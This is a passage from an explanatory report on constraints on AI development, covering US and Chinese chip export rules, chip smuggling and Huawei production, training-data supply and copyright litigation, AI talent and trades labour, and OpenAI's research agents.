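Three of these decisions, all made within seven months in 2025, reversed an earlier one. The November 2026 rule is partly a fourth reversal, because it brought back licences for some of the countries the worldwide rule would have covered.

The 2022 rule required a licence for a chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 on what is now the TPP scale and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Within about a month, Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the same change to the H100 and called the result the H800. Neither new chip needed a licence, though both kept the full arithmetic power of the originals.

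In 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed and added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It wanted to stop companies from getting round the limit with many small chips. The lower tier of the new rule covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. Its TPP is just over 1% too low for the first test, and its density is about 9% too low for the second.

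The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its worldwide rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the last week of Biden's presidency. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* explains its three tiers: the United States and 18 close allies could buy freely, countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost nothing, and everyone else faced caps. The standard cap for a country in the middle tier was 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

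The withdrawal left lawyers unsure which older rules still applied. Since 2023, companies headquartered in China had needed licences even for their subsidiaries abroad, but BIS did not confirm that this was still the case until May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

In return for permission to sell the H20 in China, Nvidia agreed in August 2025 to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump set the share for the H200 at 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect on 15 January. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6.5 terabytes per second to case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay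 any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users, and that shipments to China will not exceed half of those to US customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples from each shipment. The chips enter the country from Taiwan for these tests, which lets the government collect its share as an import tariff.

The conditions on supply reflect the present shortage, in which most chips sold to China would otherwise go to another buyer.

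### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips it was not allowed to buy, provided the chips stayed outside China and belonged to a non-Chinese company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any foreign data centre that will supply large amounts of compute to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country.

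The licence threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Llama 3.1 was trained on 16,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 5% of that number. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between them. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

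BIS also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent company is American. It considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these five countries.

The rule followed the scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

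The Commerce Department seems to have opposed the rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and saw it as a sign that the White House had forced the department to publish.

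Suppliers reacted at once. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks froze loans for related projects. But the rule controls exports, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. The article points out that Chinese companies can still legally set up data centres there and use them from China. The House of Representatives has passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export controls to remote use.

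### Smuggled and rented chips

A typical smuggling operation starts with a little-known company in Southeast Asia that orders far more servers than it could use. In the largest US case, prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through such a company, reportedly one in Bangkok. Grunewald notes that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

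Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods:

- The first adds up the cases in indictments and news reports, which come to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, discounts the weaker allegations and scales up the rest for smuggling that nobody detected. The result is about 530,000.
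- The second multiplies the number of sellers that reporters found in China by the quantity each might sell, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. The result is about 700,000.

The detection rate is the weakest part of the first method. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on tax evasion, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, not counting models that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. At 1,700 watts each, that would be nearly 900,000 H100s. Epoch AI's central estimate is 466,000 actual chips, many of them more powerful than an H100, which would draw perhaps 0.8 to 0.9 GW. The two estimates are compatible because SemiAnalysis's includes most of another year.

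SemiAnalysis keeps most of its evidence for paying clients, but Nanos and colleagues published some trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records in exports to China. Much of this gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them. The gap therefore shows that servers travel through other countries, which is legal for ordinary servers. Prices are stronger evidence of smuggling, because servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found a similar gap without relying on Taiwan's figures. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports.

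Investigators can document only a small part of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that studies illicit networks, traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents is about 3% of the world's AI compute, but about a third of China's. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is nearly right for Nvidia, given the 3% share. The two shares imply that China had about 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or 9% of the world's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about twice as much as China had.

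That total leaves out chips rented abroad. The Japanese company Datasection, for example, signed contracts worth over $1.2 billion to give Tencent access to B200s, according to Fudzilla's *Chinese AI Giants skirt export ban with GPU rentals* (2025). Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the compute available to China.

### Huawei's output

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's 2026 output will be equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

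The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, not processor dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC, China's main advanced chipmaker, could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 output by where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type, probably Chinese |
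| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

The 910C is the most powerful of these chips, so those with foreign memory provide over 40% of the computing power. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

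Officials have underestimated Huawei before. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, said in mid-2025 that it could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI's estimate is four times that, although many of the chips contained processor dies made by TSMC or memory from South Korea.

### Beijing's limits on trade

After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of them and then required Chinese companies to get approval before buying H200s. Nvidia had apparently sold no H200s by spring 2026, according to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, which cites remarks by the US commerce secretary. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 had arrived by November. IFP (2026) had calculated that the US rule could permit up to a million, so by Grunewald's estimate China took about 4% of the maximum.

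US licensing requirements may explain part of the shortfall, but the need for Chinese government approval was probably the tighter limit. A Chinese company needs permission from both governments, so sales of the H200 might hardly have changed if the US had dropped its conditions. US restrictions matter more for the B200 and other newer chips, which the US still refuses to license and Chinese buyers clearly want.

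China also proposed export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Since China's leading developers publish many of their models, much of what they now offer would be exempt. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

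### The dispute over whether controls work

Supporters of the controls point to the gap in computing power. IFP estimated that if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and none were smuggled, it would gain 31 times as much new AI compute as China. Allowing sales of the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's latest chips, would reduce that advantage to less than four times. The 31-fold figure is an upper limit because many chips reach China illegally. Black-market prices also suggest that the controls have an effect, since smuggled servers can cost one and a half to two times the normal price, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if they could get the chips legally.

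CEPA adds that controls work only if they are updated as hardware improves, because a limit set in 2023 is out of date for the hardware of 2026. The delays in restricting two earlier chips support this, as BIS took about a year to close the gap that allowed A800 exports and more than a year to restrict the H20.

Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in China for much of his career, argues that export controls push China to become independent sooner. He says American models' lead over Chinese ones shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the controls tightened. He also says scarcity forced developers such as DeepSeek to use chips more efficiently, and notes that Chinese companies have begun adapting their models to Chinese chips.

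The shrinking lead is weak evidence that China can do without American chips, because almost half of its compute came from smuggled or rented chips. It is better evidence that a large advantage in compute does not guarantee an equally large one in models. Graylin himself accepts that restrictions on Chinese chipmakers have limited them in the short term and that their products are still one or two generations behind.

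Patel and colleagues take a position between the two. They favour strict controls on chipmaking equipment but would let Chinese companies rent chips abroad, because American firms earn the profits and the US government can monitor the work and cut off access almost immediately. They add that renting makes China less motivated, even if only slightly, to use its own chips. Supporters of the November rule would reply that a model trained on rented chips is just as capable, and that nobody can take it back when the rental ends.

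Much of the argument over export licences depends on whether China would invest less in its own chips if it could buy American ones. Beijing's treatment of the H20 and H200 suggests that it would cut investment little, if at all. When Washington offered these chips, Beijing held its own companies back from buying them and pressed developers to prepare their models for Chinese hardware. It may have done so partly because it had learned from earlier controls not to rely on American suppliers. If so, the controls have already pushed China towards independence, and relaxing them now would not undo that.

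### Foreign availability

A licence requirement binds the seller, so it limits the buyer only if the buyer cannot get an equivalent chip elsewhere. BIS rules account for this problem, known as foreign availability, by giving some applications a case-by-case review if an uncontrolled foreign product does the same job.

The effect of refusing a licence is roughly:

share of supply lost = refused sales ÷ (refused sales + supply from elsewhere)

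If the US refused to license a million H200s that Chinese companies would otherwise have bought, the effect on China's supply would depend on how many chips it could make or smuggle. IFP expected such a purchase to be four times what China could make for itself in 2026, which implies that a refusal would cut China's possible supply by 80%. Epoch AI's higher estimate of Huawei's output, 880,000 H100 equivalents, implies a 53% cut. If smugglers also brought in another 480,000, Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025, the cut would be 42%. With the same amount of smuggling, it would be about 15% if Huawei could make 5 million.

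How long the licence stays effective therefore depends on China's memory makers as well as on the US government. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, although it thinks Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. China will probably not make chips that match American ones for training the largest models this decade. Foreign availability is likely to rise sooner for chips used to run models day to day, because fast memory can make up for slow arithmetic in that work and a developer can use many slower chips.

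## Training data

Developers have trained frontier models largely on text that people published on the web. The supply of this text is limited and grows far more slowly than training datasets do. Copyright law, contracts and privacy rules can also restrict developers' right to use it. So far, these restrictions have mostly cost developers money, and only a small amount compared with their spending on chips.

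### The stock of human text

Nobody can count all the text on the web, so Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper they revised in 2024, estimate it with a simple formula:

stock in tokens = web pages × bytes of text per page ÷ bytes per token

"Will we run out of data?" uses Google's search index, about 250 billion pages, as a stand-in for the public web. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, the index holds about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Adding private pages, such as closed social media, raises the estimated total to about 3,100 trillion.

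Much of the web is spam or near-duplicates. Villalobos and colleagues judged that, once duplicates were removed, developers could train on 10% to 40% of the remaining text without making the model noticeably worse. They also judged that training on the same text repeatedly could have the same effect as having three to five times as much text. With both adjustments, Epoch AI estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% chance that it lies between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion.

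The largest datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years of that growth would take them to about 330 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues therefore forecast that a single training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use the whole stock in about 2028, and probably between 2026 and 2032. In the 2022 version of their paper, they had expected high-quality text to run out by 2026, but developers then learned to get more out of the text they had, partly by repeating it (Fortune, 2024).

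The 2028 forecast still looks reasonable. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 1% of the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at which the stock of text would run out. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach that threshold around the middle of 2028. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of Grok 4's size needs about 41 trillion tokens, even if all its compute is used to train on text. Many developers train on more text than the rule suggests, which could bring the date forward by about a year, but they now also use part of their compute for methods that need little new text.

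New web pages are becoming a less reliable source of human writing. The Pew Research Center found in August 2026 that more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's launch showed signs of AI authorship, according to The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026).

### Substitutes for new text

The cheapest substitute is to train on the same text again. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, describe the effect with a formula from earlier work, which in words is:

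prediction error = minimum error + error from a small model + error from too little training + penalty for repetition

Each extra pass over the training data reduces the error from too little training but adds error from repetition, because the model starts to memorise the text instead of learning general patterns. The error from repetition is larger for bigger models and smaller datasets, so beyond some point more compute on the same data makes the model worse.

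Baron and colleagues trained models on 100 million tokens of web text. The best earlier recipe reached its lowest error at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The researchers adjusted the training settings to suit the model size and the number of passes over the data, then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. At 10²⁰ FLOP, this reduced perplexity by 14%, from about 28.5 to 24.5. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between.

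Slightly more than half of this gain needed no extra compute, since the method reduced perplexity by 8% at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The rest took ten times as much compute. Meta trained Llama 3 on 150,000 times as much text as this experiment used, so the result is only suggestive for frontier models. Running several models for every answer also takes a lot of compute, although *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes ways to compress such a group into one model.

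Images and video could add about as much training data as the text on the indexed web. Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion seconds of video and perhaps as many images, and that each second or image equals about 22 tokens. The total is over 400 trillion tokens, but it is less clear how much this data would improve a model's reasoning or writing.

Models can also generate training data. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But if developers train each model on the unfiltered output of the last, rare facts and unusual phrasing gradually disappear and errors build up, a problem called model collapse. Mixing in human text and discarding bad output both reduce the problem. Epoch AI speculated that generating enough good data for a large training run would take about as much compute as the run itself. If so,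 developers could make up for a shortage of text only if they had enough chips.

Reinforcement learning needs even less human text. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check a proof or test code.

Training on model-generated answers works much less well when the checking is unreliable. Suppose a model solves 10% of its problems, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Of every 1,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so 31% of the accepted answers are wrong. On harder problems, where the model is right only 1% of the time, 83% of the accepted answers are wrong. A checker that is good enough for easy problems can therefore be too unreliable for the hard ones that developers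 most want their models to learn.

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that the real shortage is of independent evidence that text is true. A business plan, for example, may take years to succeed or fail. They propose learning from commerce, where a cleared payment or a delivered shipment can confirm that an agent did its job. Both work for Alibaba, which has plenty of such records, but their argument about the shortage doesn't depend on this proposal. Epoch AI is more hopeful that models can judge essays and research papers, since reviewing is usually easier than writing, but warns that progress may level off if those judgments are imperfect.

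### Websites that refuse crawlers

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy pages. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask that crawlers stay away, but developers can ignore the request. Owners can also put pages behind a login or block crawlers' network addresses. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for roughly a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

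The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training datasets, studied C4, a widely used collection of web text. It found that in the year to mid-2024, robots.txt restrictions closed off about 5% of all tokens in C4 and 28% of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of all tokens.

Developers would run out of text only slightly sooner even if they lost a large share of it, because datasets grow so fast. At 2.4-fold growth a year, losing 5% of the stock moves that date forward by about three weeks, and losing 45% moves it forward by about eight months. The loss of quality may matter more, because news sites and forums are among the most likely to withhold their text, and developers cannot easily replace recent reporting or expert answers with more pages from elsewhere.

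### Fair use in the United States

US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that AI companies could train on books they had bought but not on pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Two days later, another judge ruled for Meta, largely because the authors suing it offered little evidence of lost sales. He suggested that authors with better evidence would often win. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* reports that both judges limited their decisions to the facts before them.

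Anthropic still faced a trial over its pirated copies. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work, depending partly on whether the infringement was deliberate, so the 482,460 books at issue could have cost it between $360 million and $72 billion. It settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, and Silicon Canals reports that Anthropic is paying in four instalments through September 2027.

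The first appeals court ruling on AI training went against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a legal search tool with questions based on the case summaries in Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit Court of Appeals held that copying 2,243 of these summaries was not fair use. Ross had argued that its customers never saw the summaries. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the court gave more weight to the product's purpose, which was to replace Westlaw. Ross could have written its questions from public court opinions instead, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".

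Madigan (2026), writing for a copyright owners' group in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sees the ruling as a warning to companies such as OpenAI. But the court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI. A general chatbot competes less directly with any one book than Ross did with Westlaw, and much of the dispute is about whether large numbers of AI-written books would count as harm to the market for human-written ones. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reported in November that the courts had still not settled the question.

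### Licences and European rules

Some developers have bought permission to train on copyrighted material instead of waiting for the courts to decide whether they need it. OpenAI has agreements with Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media, among others. Most prices are secret, but OpenAI's deal with News Corp was reportedly worth over $250 million over five years, and Google's deal with Reddit was reportedly worth about $60 million a year.

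Alsup's ruling also made second-hand books attractive to AI companies. By July 2026 these companies were ordering 1,000 to a million copies at a time, and booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months, according to TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up used books in bulk").

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to respect these opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data. These requirements are meant to cover any model sold in the EU, even if it was trained elsewhere. In November 2025 a Munich court held that the data-mining exception did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised.

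### Cost compared with compute

A 1 GW AI campus costs about $27 million a day, based on Patel's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt spread over five years. The table compares the cost of data with that daily cost, assuming $20 to buy and scan a used book.

| Expense | Cost | Equivalent time for a 1 GW campus |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's settlement | $1.5 billion, once | 55 days |
| OpenAI's licence from News Corp | About $50 million a year | 2 days a year |
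| Google's licence from Reddit | About $60 million a year | 2 days a year |
| A million used books | $20 million, once | 18 hours |

Under the EU's rules, developers must spend some staff time on compliance and lose access to text whose owners have opted out. There is no reliable public estimate of what either costs them, but an opt-out reduces the stock of available training text just as blocking a crawler does.

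No public evidence shows that data rights have delayed a frontier training run. Training compute kept growing about fivefold a year while these cases were in court, and Anthropic remained one of the leading developers after agreeing to the largest copyright settlement in US history. Companies disclose little about their data, so restricted access may have made some models worse without outsiders knowing. But for the largest developers, data rights have mainly raised costs.

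The cost of lawsuits, settlements and licences favours rich companies. Ross shut down in 2021, five years before it lost its appeal, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. A university or small company could not have paid Anthropic's settlement, and may struggle to afford the licences that larger rivals buy. A company that copied books before paying for them also had the use of them in the meantime.

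Data rights are affordable partly because developers still get most of their text free. A 100,000-word book contains about 125,000 tokens, so the $1.5 billion Anthropic paid came to 2.4 cents a token for roughly 60 billion tokens. At that rate, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would have cost $360 billion. Developers could not pay that much for the whole web, so if higher courts rejected fair use for generative AI, they would have to negotiate much lower rates, rely on older and openly licensed text, or persuade Congress to change the law. Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, which would stop even a developer that could afford a bill like Anthropic's. The New York Times has asked for this remedy against OpenAI's models.

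### Data in private hands

Hospitals, companies and governments hold large amounts of data that web crawlers can't reach. These records are easy to copy, so the limit on access is entirely institutional.

The largest private stocks of text are on social media and messaging services. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that each holds around a quadrillion tokens, and that using both would make the supply of text last about a year and a half longer. They doubted this would happen, because it would gravely violate users' privacy and because rival companies control different parts of the data.

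Hospital records would add little to the total amount of training data, but they could be valuable because they often show what happened after a treatment, an independent check that most medical text lacks. US hospitals generally need a patient's authorisation to release records for AI training, unless they first remove identifying details. From March 2029, a new EU regulation will let companies apply for permits to train AI systems on most kinds of health data in secure facilities.

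Companies have records of which designs failed and which repairs worked. They can license these records to an AI developer, but training a model on them may help the developer's other customers compete with the company that supplied them. Business contracts with AI suppliers therefore usually forbid training on the customer's data.

Governments can choose to open their own archives. China has a particular reason to, because only 1.3% of web content is in Chinese, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). If Chinese makes up a similar share of web text, the indexed web holds under 7 trillion tokens of Chinese, less than half of what Meta used for Llama 3. Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

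## Researchers, engineers and electricians

AI developers need researchers to design models, engineers to run chip factories and electricians to wire data centres. All three take years to train, and visa rules, contracts and travel bans limit where they can work. In 2026 AI agents took over a growing share of research tasks, so research became limited less by the supply of researchers and more by compute for experiments. Agents have done far less to relieve the shortage of electricians.

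### Training time and know-how

A US doctorate in computer science usually takes five or six years, and an electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five. More funding can add training places, but the extra people qualify years later, so skill is mainly a capacity limit. Some skills can't be taught in a classroom. Zeiss's mirror makers presumably learned much of their work on the job, since no other company makes mirrors for EUV machines.

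Non-compete agreements are an institutional limit on the supply of researchers, because they keep trained people out of the field for as long as they last. California has refused to enforce most of them since 1872, so a researcher there can leave one AI company and join a rival within days, which spreads know-how and leaves the total supply of researchers unchanged. In Britain, Google DeepMind has paid some departing staff not to join competitors for up to a year, Business Insider reported in 2025. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years.

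### Where AI researchers train and work

China educates more of the world's leading AI researchers than any other country, but the United States employs more of them. MacroPolo, a think tank that was part of the Paulson Institute, traced the careers of researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree there | 47% | 18% |
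| Worked there in 2022 | 28% | 42% |

China's share of the jobs had risen from 11% in 2019, so more of its graduates were staying or returning. Most of those already in America stayed. The Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 were still at US institutions in 2025. But Chinese developers are relying less on foreign training. A Hoover Institution study of researchers named on DeepSeek's papers found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.

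Competition for the best-known researchers has pushed their pay very high. In 2025 Meta offered one 24-year-old, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years, according to the New York Times. A 1 GW AI campus costs about $10 billion a year, so the offer equals about nine days of that cost. A researcher who made such a campus 1% more productive would produce a gain worth $100 million a year. Ordinary staff earn far less, but the Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average stock award in 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee. Offers on this scale mostly move researchers between companies. They may also attract more students to the field, but it will take years before those students can contribute.

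### Visas and travel limits

On 19 September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main US work visa for skilled foreigners, for an initial 12 months. Guidance a month later exempted people already in the United States who were changing from another visa, such as foreign students who had just finished a doctorate. A federal judge upheld the fee in December 2025.

The fee is a small obstacle for a leading AI company. It comes to about 7% of one year's average stock award at OpenAI, and the company pays it once. Researchers with a strong record can often instead use the O-1 visa for "extraordinary ability", which has neither the fee nor an annual cap. The fee is a much bigger obstacle for a university or start-up that wants to hire a young researcher from abroad.

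The government also changed the lottery that decides who gets most H-1B visas. Since February 2026, the lottery has given better odds to applicants with higher pay for their occupation and region. The Department of Homeland Security estimated that the best-paid group would have a 61% chance and the lowest-paid group a 15% chance, compared with about 30% for everyone under the old system. This probably helps frontier developers and hurts employers who hire beginners.

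China restricts AI researchers' travel abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Such limits keep know-how in the country, but they also cut researchers off from foreign colleagues and may discourage Chinese researchers abroad from going home.

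### Shortages in the trades

US contractors already struggle to find enough workers. In an August 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors, 92% of firms that were hiring had trouble filling jobs, and 45% said labour shortages had delayed projects. Another trade body, Associated Builders and Contractors, estimated that the industry needed 439,000 more workers that year than it would normally hire. Both groups lobby for more training and easier immigration, so they have reason to stress the problem.

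The United States has about 819,000 electricians, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and over 6,000 workers of all kinds were building OpenAI's 1.2 GW campus in Abilene in late 2025. If every campus needed as many workers per gigawatt, and a third of them were electricians, building 21 GW at once would occupy about 35,000 electricians, or 4% of the country's total. The 84 GW that SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2030 would occupy 17%. OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that its plans for the next five years would need about a fifth of the country's skilled tradespeople. That looks much too high for data centres alone, and OpenAI was asking for government support at the time.

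Even 4% can cause a severe local shortage. Abilene has only about 130,000 residents, so most of a crew that size has to come from elsewhere. Developers can pay electricians to travel, which takes them away from work on houses, factories and power lines. They can also have parts of the electrical system assembled in a factory.

Training more electricians is slow partly because apprentices learn under supervision. Suppose a state allows one apprentice for every three qualified electricians, and training takes four years. Then for every 12 electricians, at most one apprentice can qualify each year, which limits growth to about 8% a year before counting retirements. A one-to-one rule would allow 25%. Some states set such ratios, mainly for safety, and could relax them. The first extra electricians would qualify four years later, though apprentices do useful work long before then.

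Chip factories need technicians and engineers as well as builders. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Oxford Economics projected in 2023 that the US chip industry would add 115,000 jobs by 2030 and fail to fill 67,000 of them at current graduation rates. Technician jobs made up 39% of the gap, and many of them need two years of training or less.

Companies can bring in experienced workers from abroad if visas allow it, as TSMC did when a lack of skilled installers delayed its Arizona factory. In September 2025 immigration officers detained 475 people at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. More than 300 were South Koreans, many of whom were there to install equipment. Hyundai expected the raid to delay the plant by at least two to three months, an entirely institutional delay because the skilled workers were already on site.

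### Research tasks that agents complete

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its human researchers worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). People still set the priorities and chose which results to pursue. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention.

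OpenAI's November follow-up estimated how often agents finished tasks without any help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. OpenAI cautioned that the rise does not measure improvement in the agents alone, because its researchers may have changed what they gave the agents. The figures overstate the improvement if researchers learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, but understate it if they became more ambitious.

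Researchers are using agents more. The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, up from about $600 in mid-August. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds the same pace. But spending is a poor measure of progress, since it also rises when researchers switch to more expensive models.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose useful experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, a narrower skill that the paper calls experimental taste. Its eight AI research problems included selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested proposed experiments, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it on one H100 and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on that chip.

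They also recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to attempt the problems with the same coding agent and the same budget. The best expert attempt on each problem set the standard:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed for the same score

Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The best models are getting much faster at reaching good results, with their multiplier doubling about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

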